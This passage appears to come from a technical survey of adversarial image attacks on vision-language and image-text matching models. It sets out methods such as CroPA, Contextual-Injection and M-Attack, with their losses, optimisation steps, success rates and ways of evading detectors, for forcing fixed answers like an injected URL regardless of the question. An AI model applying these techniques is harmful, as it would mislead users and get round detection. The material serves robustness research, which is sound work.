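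The first average pulls the picture towards the whole group of texts, 50 of them for search and 10 for classification. The second makes the picture less conspicuous to a detector by keeping it near 20 to 25 ordinary pictures. Pictures and texts occupy separate regions of the shared space, so a picture that moves close to the texts would otherwise stand out from other pictures. The weight α sets the balance between the two averages and is zero when the attacker expects no detector.

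Zhang and colleagues perturbed the pictures with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and tested them on texts they had not used as proxies. The results below are averages over three models and two datasets. For search, success means the perturbed picture ranked first.

| Task | Illusion Attack | Proxy Targeted Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, no detector | 93.2% | 98.3% |
| Classification, with detector | 20.0% | 84.2% |
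| Search, no detector | 46.5% | 77.7% |
| Search, with detector | 14.8% | 61.8% |

Without a detector, the extra texts help most in search, where the possible queries differ more. The new pictures are also harder to detect than the Illusion Attack's, especially in classification. Four standard detectors ranked the Illusion Attack's pictures very near the top for suspicion. The new pictures ranked on average between the top 22% and the top 71% for classification, but between the top 3% and the top 9% for search, so a strict detector would still catch many of them.

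#### A limit set by the variety of texts

Zhang and colleagues also derive the smallest average squared distance that a picture's vector can have from the possible target texts while still passing a detector:

(max{‖gap‖ − √(β − σ_S), 0})² + σ_T

The gap is the difference between the average text vector and the average vector of ordinary pictures, and β is the average squared distance from those pictures that the detector allows. σ_S and σ_T measure how widely the pictures and texts spread around their averages. Raising β shrinks the first term and can reduce it to zero. The attacker cannot shrink σ_T by changing the picture, because one vector cannot be close to many scattered texts at once. Zhang and colleagues measured σ_T as 0.11 for class texts and 0.59 for search captions.

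Their experiments with different templates support this. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, pictures tuned to the template "a photo of a" followed by the class name succeeded 99.6% of the time on that template. Templates with random words or characters reduced the rate only to 95.2%, while a set of 80 handwritten templates, such as "a drawing of the" plus the class name, reduced it to 80.5%. Tuning the pictures to the handwritten templates themselves raised the 80.5% rate by only three points. Nonsense words lowered the success rate less than meaningful changes did, which suggests that meaning matters more than wording in these models.

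Knowing more about the query also helps the attacker, though not every added detail raises the success rate. In searches with ImageBind, the Illusion Attack succeeded 12.5% of the time when the attacker knew only that the query mentioned a boat, 12.9% when the attacker also knew that it mentioned a person, and 34.9% when "car" was a third known word. The Proxy Targeted Attack's success rates in the same three cases were 69.9%, 68.6% and 80.4%.

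#### Pictures that match almost any text

Matching models also allow transfer between texts that have little in common. Zhang, Suya and colleagues altered an image so that its vector moved towards the average vector of 100 random captions, using a perturbation budget of 16/255. This is almost the same goal as the Proxy Targeted Attack's with α set to zero, since an image's average similarity to a group of texts is highest when its vector points towards their average. On ImageBind, such an image was the top result for about 21,000 of 25,000 captions, while no unaltered image was the top result for more than 102.

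A picture can be tuned to match many captions because the model's embeddings of pictures and texts are separated. Averaging many captions cancels out their particular subjects and leaves the direction that captions share. The tuned pictures reached an average similarity of 0.39 to the captions, compared with 0.31 for a typical genuine match. A picture tuned to only one caption also follows that caption's subject, which doesn't help with other queries.

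This explanation casts doubt on an earlier conclusion by Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) that the effect of tuning a picture to some terms spreads to terms with related meanings. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, they tuned pictures to half of the terms for a group such as dogs or vegetables, and the pictures scored only slightly lower on most of the remaining terms. But pictures tuned to 25 randomly chosen classes also outscored between 74% and 89% of the genuine pictures for the other 975 classes, depending on the method. The researchers suggest that many of those classes are related too, but a direction shared by all captions would produce the same result even if the classes were unrelated.

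Zhang, Suya and colleagues compared two ways of grouping captions. A picture tuned to all captions containing a certain word ranked first for 28.6% of them, while one tuned to a group of captions with similar vectors ranked first for 100%. Vector similarity seems a better guide than a shared word, but this comparison didn't use new captions, and the vector-based groups were small, averaging 25 captions. The word-based pictures also did worse on their own captions than the general-purpose picture did on all captions (85%), so similarity within a group cannot be the only factor.

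These findings apply only partly to VLMs. In a matching model, the picture has to resemble the user's text, and it only needs to score higher than competing pictures. In a VLM, the target answer stays the same while the question changes, and the model has to produce every word of that answer. Varied texts may help in both cases, but the geometry of matching models does not predict how often a VLM will produce the target answer.

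### Similarity as a label and as a distance

The three-level test sorts questions into groups without measuring how far apart they are. Two rewordings count as similar whether they differ by one word or by nearly all of them. The irrelevant questions change the wording, the subject and the fit to the image at once. Asking about a child's expression when the photograph shows only a hand and a packet can also lead the model to respond as if a child were there, as InternVL-2.5 did under all three standard attacks. Any of these changes might explain the low scores on irrelevant questions.

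Wang and colleagues optimised each image to produce the target "No, there is nothing in the image" in response to one yes-or-no question about whether an object was present. They then asked five more questions of the same type about the same image, and a judge model counted wrong answers as successes. PGD's success rate fell from 100% on the original question to 39.6% on the others, compared with 22% for clean images. Most of the effect disappeared even though the new questions had the same form and suited the image. The attack can therefore fail on a question that looks very similar but asks about a different object.

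Other tests also choose their questions without measuring how similar they are. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* uses four manually written versions of a request to describe the image. *MIP against Agent* (2025) attacks AI agents that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Its perturbed patches always worked on the instruction and screenshot used to optimise them, and worked at least 30% of the time with new instructions on the same screen. However, the test divides instructions only into seen and unseen.

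No published study appears to plot the success of a targeted attack on a VLM against a measured distance between questions. The closest is *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025), which studied attacks that bypass the safety training of text-only models. It found that measured similarity between prompts had only a small effect on transfer, and that differences between individual prompts and attacks explained far more. A comparable study of VLMs would need to separately vary a question's wording, its subject and how well it fits the image. For the cigarette packet, one question could be "How many fingers are visible?", which changes the subject but still suits the photograph. Another could be "What warning appears on the bottle?", which keeps most of the wording but refers to an object that isn't in the photograph.

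## Optimising against many questions

An attacker can try to improve transfer to new questions by including more questions in the loss. Luo and colleagues found that this helps a great deal up to about ten questions and very little after that. Their Cross-Prompt Attack (CroPA) also alters each question during optimisation to make the target harder to produce, so the image is optimised under harder conditions than users' questions will create.

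### One question or several

Let L(δ, q) stand for the loss defined earlier, for question q and the image perturbed by δ. Luo and colleagues call the ordinary attack Single-P, for "single prompt". It looks for the perturbation with the lowest loss on one question:

min over δ of L(δ, q)

Multi-P adds up the losses for a set of k questions:

min over δ of L(δ, q₁) + L(δ, q₂) + … + L(δ, qₖ)

In both cases δ must stay within the perturbation budget, but minimising the sum favours perturbations that work across questions. A perturbation that makes the model say "unknown" only when the question contains the word "breed" lowers a single term of the sum, whereas one that makes "unknown" more likely after any question lowers every term.

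At each step, the attack can pick one question at random and compute only that question's term, which lowers the sum over many steps. A step then takes the same amount of compute with 100 questions as with one, but each question gets fewer steps.

### CroPA's resisting questions

The vectors that represent a question's tokens inside the language model form its embedding. Typed text can produce only the vectors that belong to the model's vocabulary, but someone with white-box access can shift them to any values. CroPA adds a perturbation η to the embedding e and chooses it to make the target answer less likely. For one question, the objective is

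min over δ of max over η of L(δ, e + η)

The inner part finds the change to the question that best resists a given image. The outer part looks for the image perturbation that does best against that resistance. Solving the inner problem fully at every step would be slow, so CroPA alternates between the two:

1. Pick one question at random from the set and add its current perturbation to its embedding. On the question's first turn there is little or no perturbation yet.
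2. Compute the loss for the perturbed image and the perturbed question.
3. Take one PGD step on the image to lower the loss, staying within the budget.
4. On every Nth step, also move the question's perturbation by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Repeat with a newly drawn question.

The printed pseudocode computes the loss with the unperturbed question, so the question's perturbation would not affect the image. The explanation describes adding both perturbations before computing the loss, as in the list above.

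After optimisation, the attacker keeps the image and discards every η. The user's question reaches the model unaltered, so CroPA does not need access to the text when the image is used.

Step 4 happens less often than step 3 because a question that changes too fast can undo the image's progress. Luo and colleagues also tried updating both the image and the question at every iteration. With a question step size of 0.01, the loss did not converge. A step size of 0.001 gave the highest success rate, although others reached a lower final loss. Updating the question less often makes larger step sizes workable, but the benefit is modest. With ten questions on OpenFlamingo, the success rate was 74% with occasional updates and 71% with updates at every iteration.

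The image and question perturbations can also be optimised against each other for only part of a run. Mittal and colleagues list settings for ten questions in which the question perturbations change every 30 steps during the first 300 of about 1,700 steps, for a total of ten updates. For the remaining 1,400 steps, the attack optimises the image against a fixed set of perturbed questions that are harder than the originals.

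### A toy example

The margin introduced earlier, the target's lead over its closest rival, shows why harder questions could help. Suppose the perturbed image raises the target's score by some number of points, and each question lowers it by a different number. The target wins when the image raises its score by more than the question lowers it.

The attacker has a photograph of a dog and three questions:

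- "What breed is the dog?" has a pull of 2.
- "Is the dog wearing a collar?" has a pull of 4.
- "How many animals are there?" has a pull of 5.

Assume the optimisation stops once the target leads by 1 point on every question it uses. Single-P uses only the breed question and stops at a push of 3. Multi-P uses all three questions and needs a push of 6, because the hardest has a pull of 5. CroPA also uses all three, but its perturbations raise each pull by 2, so the hardest question has a pull of 7 and the push has to reach 8.

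At test time, the questions are new and have no perturbation:

| New question | Pull | Single-P (push 3) | Multi-P (push 6) | CroPA (push 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What type of dog is this? | 2.5 | Target | Target | Target |
| Is the scene indoors? | 5.5 | Normal answer | Target | Target |
| What is the dog doing? | 7.5 | Normal answer | Normal answer | Target |
| Describe the photo in one sentence. | 9 | Normal answer | Normal answer | Normal answer |

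In this example, adding a fourth question with a pull of 4.5 would not change Multi-P, because its push of 6 already exceeds that pull. More questions help only if they are harder than those in the set. CroPA with the breed question alone would stop at a push of 5, less than the 6 that Multi-P reaches with three questions, so harder versions of one question do not fully replace a variety of questions.

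In a real model, unlike in the example, the same pixel change can make the target more likely after one question and less likely after another. Every token of the target also needs a positive margin. The example puts no limit on how much the pixels can change. In a real attack, such a limit may stop the image from eliciting the target after a difficult question, however long the optimisation runs.

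### Results on OpenFlamingo

Luo and colleagues tested the three methods on OpenFlamingo-9B, an open version of the VLM Flamingo, using photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They used ten questions for Multi-P and CroPA, the usual budget of 16/255 and the target "unknown", and counted only exact matches as successes.

The tests covered four kinds of prompt. General questions, such as "Are there people sitting in the image?", suit any picture, while specific questions come from VQAv2 and concern a particular picture. Classification prompts call for a label, often in one word, and captioning prompts call for a description.

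| Request | Single-P | Multi-P | CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 24% | 67% | 92% |
| Specific questions | 39% | 86% | 98% |
| Classification | 21% | 64% | 70% |
| Captioning | 5% | 31% | 34% |
| Overall | 22% | 62% | 74% |

Optimising against ten questions instead of one accounts for 40 of the 52 points by which CroPA improves on Single-P. CroPA itself adds 25 points on general questions and 12 on specific ones, but only 6 on classification and 3 on captioning.

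The captioning rate may be low because a description is normally a sentence long, so a one-word answer such as "unknown" has to replace a very different kind of reply. This explanation does not carry over to BLIP-2, where CroPA with ten questions succeeds on 84% of captioning prompts and 86% of general questions, so captioning is not inherently harder to attack. The captioning rate on OpenFlamingo also changes with the target text.

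CroPA's lead does not depend on a longer run either. Luo and colleagues found that its overall success rate passed 60% after 500 steps, while Multi-P needed more than 1,000 to reach that level. Single-P gained little after about 300 steps.

### Coverage of the embedding space

Luo and colleagues attribute CroPA's advantage to the variety of embeddings used during optimisation. CroPA can reach embeddings that no text produces, whereas Multi-P can use only questions that someone can write down, a limitation they also stress in their conference slides.

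Their evidence is a t-SNE plot, which shows high-dimensional data in two dimensions. Each point represents the average of one question's token vectors. The perturbed questions hardly overlapped with the originals. An ellipse around one set of questions and its perturbed versions was also larger than an ellipse around that set and a second set of ordinary questions. They concluded that CroPA covers more of the embedding space than extra questions do.

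A t-SNE plot is useful for seeing which points are close neighbours, and the separate groups suggest that CroPA changes the embeddings in a consistent way. But the plot is a poor guide to how much space the points cover, because t-SNE tends to spread out tight groups and compress loose ones. The area of an ellipse therefore does not measure volume in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a wide gap on the plot can correspond to a small distance between the embeddings. Averaging the tokens also discards their order, which the model uses.

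Another check by Luo and colleagues suggests that the changes to the token vectors were small. The vocabulary word closest to each perturbed vector, measured by the angle between the vectors, was always the original word. They take this as support for their account, since it confirms that some embeddings have no exact equivalent in text. But users only send embeddings that do have one, so covering the space between words must help indirectly, by making the adversarial image work better on real questions.

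The benefit may come more from the difficulty of the questions than from their coverage, as in the toy example. CroPA moves towards the positions around a question where the target is least likely, rather than picking positions at random. Luo and colleagues also compare this to training on hard cases. In their test of question step sizes, the loss rose slightly after about 500 steps while the success rate on new questions climbed sharply, which fits the idea that harder questions produce a more general perturbation.

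Replacing CroPA's optimised prompt perturbations with random ones of the same size would distinguish between the two explanations. If coverage matters most, the random perturbations should help nearly as much. Neither Luo et al. nor Mittal et al. report this test.

### How many questions are enough?

Luo and colleagues repeated the test with sets of 1 to 100 questions. The table gives overall success rates for the target "unknown". With one question, Multi-P is the same as Single-P.

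| Questions | OpenFlamingo, Multi-P | OpenFlamingo, CroPA | BLIP-2, Multi-P | BLIP-2, CroPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22% | 44% | 34% | 60% |
| 5 | 56% | 70% | 58% | 82% |
| 10 | 62% | 74% | 71% | 86% |
| 50 | 57% | 75% | 70% | 90% |
| 100 | 60% | 77% | 69% | 92% |

Multi-P gains nothing after ten questions. CroPA still improves, but using ten times as many questions adds only three points on OpenFlamingo and six on BLIP-2. Most of the OpenFlamingo gain comes from captioning, which rises from 34% to 44%, while classification falls from 70% to 68%. CroPA with five questions beats Multi-P with 100 on both models, so an image can achieve more within the budget than Multi-P does at its plateau.

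The plateau may be partly due to how similar the available questions are. The published list of general questions includes both "Are there toys in the image?" and "Are toys present in this image?", and dozens of others ask whether some object is visible. Once the set contains a few of these, another adds little. If the attack picks one question per step, a larger set also leaves fewer steps for each question. In a run of 1,700 steps, each question gets about 170 steps if there are ten questions, but only 17 if there are 100.

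Untargeted attacks gain less from extra questions because they start from a higher rate. Between 1 and 100 questions, the rate rises from 61% to 68% for untargeted Multi-P and from 63% to 81% for untargeted CroPA.

#### Extra questions on a newer model

Extra questions improved Wang and colleagues' attack much less. They attacked InternVL-2.5 with the target "Sorry, I cannot assist with it", optimising against the original question and two rewordings of it by GPT-4o. The table shows success rates for exact, similar and irrelevant test questions.

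| Attack | One question | Three questions |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 80.0 / 22.8 / 1.2% | 85.0 / 30.4 / 12.2% |
| MIM | 87.0 / 14.2 / 0.4% | 91.0 / 24.0 / 14.2% |
| VMA | 94.0 / 2.0 / 0.0% | 96.0 / 26.6 / 4.0% |

Every rate improves, but plain PGD still fails on almost nine out of ten irrelevant questions. In Luo and colleagues' work, Multi-P rose by 34 points with only five questions. Several differences between the experiments could explain the gap.

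The most likely explanation is the variety of the added questions. Two rewordings change the phrasing but not the subject, whereas Luo and colleagues used a varied collection of prompts. Results from a version of Attention Hijacking, Wang and colleagues' attack, support this. The full attack has a loss term that makes the model attend more to the image. Without that term, but with the three questions and a step size that shrinks over time, the attack succeeded on 90.7% of rewordings but only 14.0% of irrelevant questions, so better optimisation did little for questions on new subjects.

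The tests also differ in difficulty. New questions in Luo and colleagues' collection often resemble those used in the optimisation, as the two about toys do, while the irrelevant questions for InternVL-2.5 may not relate to the image.

The number of optimisation steps could matter too, since Wang and colleagues stop after 300 and Multi-P on OpenFlamingo was still improving after 1,000. The refusal is also longer than "unknown", so the attack must get more tokens right, although target length alone did not predict success in Luo and colleagues' tests.

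Finally, the models belong to different generations. *CroPA_ICLR24*, Luo's code release for the CroPA paper, points to an OpenFlamingo file now labelled "deprecated". Running Multi-P on InternVL-2.5 with ten unrelated questions would show how much of the gap comes from the questions and how much from the model.

#### Why three questions beat six

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of questions, though only for the full version of Attention Hijacking and not for PGD.

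| Questions | Exact | Similar | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.3% | 96.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| 5 | 96.0% | 95.0% | 94.6% |
| 6 | 92.0% | 92.4% | 91.6% |

They attribute the decline after three questions to the difficulty of satisfying more questions with a single image. The exact-question column fits this explanation, since with six questions the attack fails more often even on the question it started from. Its success rate on irrelevant questions is almost the same as on the exact one, so the perturbation has become less likely to produce the target at all but transfers no worse. More optimisation steps might raise the success rate.

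This attack had little room to improve, since it already reached 96% on irrelevant questions when optimised on one question. The results therefore do not show that three is the best number for PGD or CroPA. Computation time is another reason to use few questions, because Wang and colleagues add up the losses of all the questions before each step. A step of their attack took 1.12 times as long as a step of single-question PGD when it used one question, and 3.53 times as long when it used three.

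### The 2025 reproduction

Mittal and colleagues repeated the main CroPA experiments in 2025. On OpenFlamingo with the target "unknown", they measured overall success rates of 29% for Single-P, 61% for Multi-P and 77% for CroPA, close to the original 22%, 62% and 74%. Captioning was again the weakest task, at 42% for CroPA. The three methods ranked in the same order for all six target texts, with CroPA 7 to 16 points ahead of Multi-P. CroPA also kept its overall lead when the model saw example images before the attacked one.

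The overall success rate again rose with more steps, but the rates for individual tasks went up and down more than the original curves suggest. Differences of a few points on one task may therefore depend on when the run stopped.

The reproduction by Mittal and colleagues is good evidence that the published code gives the published results, but it is not fully independent because they used the original code, settings and random seeds. The code for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP crashed until they repaired it. Their main comparison of target texts covers only OpenFlamingo.

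Optimising perturbations for 50 images took over six hours, or about seven minutes per image, and used nearly all the memory of a 48-gigabyte graphics processor. The whole study used about 140 hours of processor time. An attacker with one valuable image could easily manage this, but it would be much harder for someone who wanted to protect a large collection of private photographs with the target "unknown".

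### Two additions to CroPA

Mittal and colleagues then tried to improve CroPA with two techniques that use a picture of the target, generated from the target text by Stable Diffusion XL.

#### A better starting point

CroPA normally starts from random noise or no perturbation. The new version first looks for a perturbation that makes the vision encoder's output for the photograph resemble its output for the generated picture:

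starting δ = the perturbation within the budget that minimises ‖f(x + δ) − f(x_target)‖²

Here f is the vision encoder and x_target is the generated picture. CroPA then continues from that point, with 20 to 25 seconds of extra computation per image. The printed algorithm is unclear about this stage, because it keeps minimising the same distance and never uses the questions or the target answer. The label "CroPA+Init" and the listed settings imply that the usual CroPA loss follows.

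On BLIP-2, the new starting point raised targeted success from 84% to 93% for the target "bomb", from 82% to 88% for "very good" and from 85% to 93% for "too late". Mittal and colleagues argue that results on min-max problems depend heavily on where the optimisation starts, and that the generated picture gives it a meaningful direction.

The evidence for the role of meaning is thin. For "bomb", the CLIP score for how well the perturbation matched the target text rose only from 21.8 to 23.1. It is also unclear what a picture of "too late" should contain, yet that target gained as much as "bomb". Starting from a generated picture of something unrelated would show whether the content matters or whether any strong signal in the encoder would work.

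#### A loss inside the vision encoder

The other addition changes the loss throughout the optimisation. In the encoder's self-attention layers, attention weights set how much each patch receives from the others, and value vectors carry the information itself. Mittal and colleagues adapted an existing untargeted attack that distorts the value vectors, and instead pulled them towards those of the generated picture:

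total loss = CroPA loss − λ × (cosine similarity between the two sets of value vectors)

They set the weight λ to 5 and used the middle and later layers of the encoder. One of their formulas subtracts a distance instead of a similarity, which would push the vectors apart, but their algorithm uses the form above. For the target "bomb", the targeted success rate rose from 84% to 97% on BLIP-2 and from 82% to 93% on OpenFlamingo.

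#### How large are the gains?

Several of the comparison figures look like copying errors. The BLIP-2 rates listed without the new starting point for "unknown" and "I am sorry" are identical to the OpenFlamingo rates elsewhere in the paper. The apparent gain for "unknown" is 13 points, from 77% to 90%, but it would be only 4 points if measured from the 86% that Luo and colleagues found on BLIP-2.

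The OpenFlamingo test of the value-vector loss has a similar problem. In its Multi-P and CroPA rows, three of the four task rates exactly match those in a BLIP-2 row for a different target text. The high success rates with the additions may be correct, but the size of the improvement over plain CroPA is uncertain.

These within-model gains are in producing the chosen text, but Mittal and colleagues measured the gains in cross-image and cross-model transfer only by untargeted success. By that measure, the value-vector loss raised transfer between BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP from 51% with plain CroPA to 69%. Luo and colleagues found an exact-match rate of 8% for transfer between the same two models.

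## Changing what the image means to the model

Multi-P and CroPA vary the question during optimisation so that the attack works on unknown questions. Another approach changes the image's internal representation, so that a photograph of a cat reaches the language model with the features of a dog. The language model then answers any question as if the photograph showed a dog. This works well for making a model identify a different object, but poorly for making it output a chosen sentence.

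### Why an attacked cat is still a cat

A language model computes probabilities for the next token at every position in its input, including those of the image tokens and the question. Normally only the prediction at the last position is used, because the earlier ones predict input the model already has. *Enhancing Cross-Prompt Transferability in Vision-Language Models through Contextual Injection of Target Tokens* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) also decodes the earlier positions to find out what an attacked image contributes to the context.

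In their example, an ordinary attack perturbed a photograph of a cat so that the model answered "dog". The most likely words at the image and text positions still mostly described a cat, and "cat" had a lower loss there than "dog". Such an attack can change the answer to one question while leaving plenty of evidence for a cat, which the model can use to answer another question.

Yang and colleagues also tested how far a false statement in the text can mislead BLIP-2. They put "This image shows" and a target word before each prompt. BLIP-2 gave the target answer in 74% of tests for "dog" and 45% for "fish", but only 12% for "sure" and 11% for "unknown". False context can therefore redirect many answers, at least when the target is something a picture could show.

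### The Contextual-Injection Attack

The Contextual-Injection Attack (CIA) tries to create both kinds of false context by changing only the pixels. It combines three losses:

- **Image positions, L_v.** This loss is low when the target word is likely at every image position. In BLIP-2, all 32 image tokens should decode to "dog".
- **Text positions, L_t.** This loss is low when a false description, such as "This image shows a dog", is likely at the positions of the text input.
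- **Output, L_o.** This is the usual loss on the target answer.

The total is a weighted sum:

L = α × (β × L_v + (1 − β) × L_t) + (1 − α) × L_o

Yang and colleagues set both α and β to 0.6, which gives weights of 0.36 for the image positions, 0.24 for the text positions and 0.40 for the output. Suppose the output loss has fallen to 0.2, while the image and text losses are still 6 and 4. An attack that used only the output loss would have little left to reduce. The total CIA loss is 2.16 + 0.96 + 0.08 = 3.20, nearly all of it from the image and text positions, so the optimisation keeps changing how the model represents the picture.

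The false description is only a goal for the optimisation. When someone uses the finished image, their question reaches the model unaltered.

#### Results on BLIP-2

Yang and colleagues tested 21 one-word targets on BLIP-2, using the usual perturbation budget of 16/255 and prompts from the collection Luo and colleagues built for CroPA. The table shows average success rates.

| Request | Single-P | Multi-P | CroPA | CIA |
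|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 51.7% | 61.0% | 83.0% | 93.0% |
| Captioning | 38.9% | 51.8% | 71.7% | 85.6% |
| Questions about the image | 20.5% | 28.5% | 47.8% | 71.9% |
| Overall | 37.0% | 47.1% | 67.5% | 83.5% |

CIA's largest gain over CroPA is 24 points, on questions about the image. These questions are also the hardest for every method, probably because many are about something other than the main object. In one example, BLIP-2 was asked whether any bicycles were visible and, if not, what the image contained. It answered "A dog in this image" when given CIA's picture, but only that there were no bicycles when given CroPA's.

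CIA also came first on two other models, with lower rates. It reached 62.4% on InstructBLIP and 59.1% on LLaVA, while CroPA reached 40.5% and 33.9%.

The two context losses work much better together than separately. With only the image positions, the success rate on BLIP-2 was 48.7%, and with only the text positions it was 44.7%. Both rates are close to Multi-P's and well below CroPA's. The combination reached 83.5%, whereas adding the two separate gains over Single-P would give only about 56%. Yang and colleagues found that the combined attack also had the lowest loss at the output, but they do not explain why the two contexts reinforce each other so strongly.

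#### Where CIA loses

CroPA did better on one of the 21 targets. For "bad", CIA succeeded in 37.0% of tests and CroPA in 62.5%.

Yang and colleagues argue that emotional words are harder to inject because they have no clear visual counterpart. This may make them harder targets for every attack, but it does not explain why CIA lost on "bad". CIA averaged 73.4% on emotional words, 84.6% on harmful objects and 92.5% on common objects, and the order was the same for Single-P and CroPA. But CIA's lead over CroPA was largest for emotional words, at 21 points compared with 10 for common objects. CIA also reached 86.7% on "good", which is no easier to photograph than "bad".

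#### How large is the advantage over CroPA?

The comparison probably overstates CIA's lead. Yang and colleagues measured 55.5% for CroPA and 81.6% for CIA on BLIP-2 with the target "unknown". Luo and colleagues had reported 60% for CroPA with one question and 86% with ten, using the same budget. CroPA with ten questions may therefore do about as well as CIA, at least for this target.

The two studies use different images and may also define success differently. Luo and colleagues required an exact match, but Yang and colleagues describe success only as misleading the model. For the target "dog", Yang and colleagues present "A dog in this image" as a good result, though it would fail an exact match.

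CIA's success rate also depends on which meaningless character the attack uses to pad the text when it computes the text loss. Changing this character from "@" to "!" raised the rate from 83.5% to 89.1%.

### Attacks on the vision encoder alone

CIA needs gradients from the language model. Many other attacks use only a vision encoder and optimise without a question. The attacker chooses a target picture and perturbs the photograph until the encoder gives both images similar vectors.

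To see why this could work for any question, let z(x) stand for the image tokens of picture x, and A(z, q) for the model's answer to question q. If the perturbed photograph had exactly the same image tokens as the target picture, then

A(z(x + δ), q) = A(z(x_target), q) for every question q

If an attack made an image look exactly like a target picture to the model, the model would answer every question as if the user had uploaded the target picture. Real attacks achieve only a partial match, so some of the original content remains. The model may then describe the main object from the target picture but the background from the original.

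#### Matching a text or a picture

In 2023, Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the target vector. One moves the photograph's vector towards a target text's vector. The other uses an image generator to turn the text into a picture, then moves the photograph's vector towards the picture's. They used 100 PGD steps and changed each pixel value by at most 8/255.

Picture matching worked better than text matching when other models described the photographs, although text matching worked better on the surrogate. With one version of CLIP, text matching raised the photograph's similarity to the target text from 0.14 to 0.57, while picture matching raised it only to 0.30. For BLIP, the average similarity between the description and the target text was 0.45 for clean photographs, 0.48 after text matching and 0.76 after picture matching. The effect was much smaller on some models, such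 as LLaVA, whose score rose only from 0.39 to 0.40 even with picture matching.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that text matching overfits the surrogate. Later attacks mostly match pictures.

#### M-Attack's random crops

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* begins by examining perturbations from earlier attacks that had failed on commercial models. These perturbations were spread almost evenly over the image and had little recognisable structure. The models' answers often suggested that something was wrong with the image but didn't identify the target. Depending on the attack and model, 6% to 76% of answers used vague terms such as "blurry" or "abstract".

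M-Attack changes the part of the photograph that has to match the target. At each step it does the following:

1. It cuts a random rectangle, covering between 50% and 100% of the perturbed photograph, and enlarges it to full size.
2. It crops the target picture in the same way, or uses the whole picture.
3. It passes both through three versions of CLIP and computes the cosine similarity of each pair of vectors.
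4. It changes the pixels to raise the average similarity, staying within the budget.

Over 300 steps, the attack optimises many overlapping crops of the photograph to each resemble the target on its own. Most crops include the centre, so target details build up there.

Matching the two whole pictures gave the highest similarity on the surrogates but the lowest success rate on the attacked models. Cropping the photograph raised the success rate, while cropping the target had little effect. The crops may help for the same reason that CroPA's harder questions do.

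#### Matching more of the encoder

M-Attack matches one summary vector per picture, but most VLMs pass the vectors of individual patches to the language model. A perturbation could match the summary vector while leaving many patch vectors unchanged. To address this, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces PRAF-Attack, which builds on M-Attack's crops and also matches patch vectors and features from the encoder's intermediate layers.

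PRAF-Attack selects a few intermediate layers where matching the target would change the pixels in roughly the same direction as matching the final summary vector. Within those layers, it uses only the 60% of patches that already resemble the target most, because the two pictures have different layouts and forcing a patch of sky to match a face would be counterproductive. The target picture starts at 56 by 56 pixels and becomes sharper in two stages, so that the attack matches the overall scene before the details.

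In a test on five models, the full PRAF-Attack method succeeded in 81.4% of cases on average. Removing the intermediate layers lowered the rate to 62.8%. Matching more patches should also help with questions about different parts of the picture, but the tests cannot confirm this because they use only one request.

### Which questions did these papers ask?

Encoder attacks have a good theoretical reason to transfer between questions, yet most of the papers assume this transfer and do not measure it.

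Zhao and colleagues used the same question, "what is the content of this image?", for all their scores. Other questions appear in illustrative examples, such as sample conversations with MiniGPT-4. In one, the target was a robot playing in a field. The model described a robot when asked for the interesting point of the image, and its reply to a follow-up question was about robots in agriculture. The second reply is weak evidence of transfer, because the model's first answer was already part of the conversation.

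The success rates for M-Attack and PRAF-Attack are both based on captions. Wang, Ma and colleagues say they followed earlier work in using the same request for all evaluations, which asked for one sentence of no more than 20 words. They tested 12 models on 1,000 pairs of images but did not ask a second question.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* goes a little further. Its attack, VISTA, covers parts of the photograph with grey squares and observes how a model's answers change, then concentrates the perturbation on the regions that matter most. After generating the images, the researchers tested them with four requests:

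| Request | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Describe this image." | 93% | 81% | 64% |
| A detailed description of the main subject | 91% | 80% | 61% |
| A concise description of the objects and scene | 92% | 82% | 64% |
| The main visual contents | 90% | 80% | 62% |

Each model's rates vary by at most three points across the four requests, so the attack does not depend on their exact wording. But all four ask for a description, so they would count as similar questions in the three-level test. VISTA has no results for a question such as "Is anyone wearing a hat?" Its scoring is also much more lenient than that test's exact match, because a judge's similarity score of 0.3 is enough for success.

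*Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) measures transfer between tasks. The attack optimises a logo to change how a model classifies an image, then reuses the same images for captioning and question answering without further optimisation. The tested models include LLaVA, OpenFlamingo, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. The target object appeared in 30% of captions for ordinary images and 41% for infrared ones. For questions about which objects were present, the rates were 23% and 47%. The evaluation distinguished objects in the scene from pictures printed on the logo, so merely describing the logo's design did not count as a success.

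These rates show that a concept can carry over from one task to another, but less reliably than the caption results might suggest. They come from tests of a wearable logo rather than a faint change to every pixel, so they do not predict how well M-Attack or PRAF-Attack would perform.

### Forcing a concept and forcing a sentence

Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a dog so that its image tokens resemble those of a cat asleep on a sofa. Another attacker perturbs the same photograph to force the sentence "Visit www.example.com". If both attacks work perfectly, the answers are:

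| Question | Forced concept | Forced sentence |
|---|---|---|
| What animal is this? | "A cat" | "Visit www.example.com" |
| What is it doing? | "Sleeping" | "Visit www.example.com" |
| Is the scene outdoors? | "No" | "Visit www.example.com" |
| How many dogs are there? | "None" | "Visit www.example.com" |

When an attack forces a concept onto an image, the model's answer should still change with the question. Encoder attacks suit this goal because they alter the content the language model receives, and the model then answers normally. The attacker does not have to predict the question or choose the words of the reply.

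The same property makes these attacks unsuitable for forcing a fixed sentence. No ordinary picture makes a VLM reply "Visit www.example.com" when someone asks how many dogs there are. Even a picture of the printed address would get that reply mainly when the question is about the text. To force the sentence after any question, the attacker has to control how the language model responds, so Wang and colleagues include the words of the answer in the loss for Attention Hijacking.

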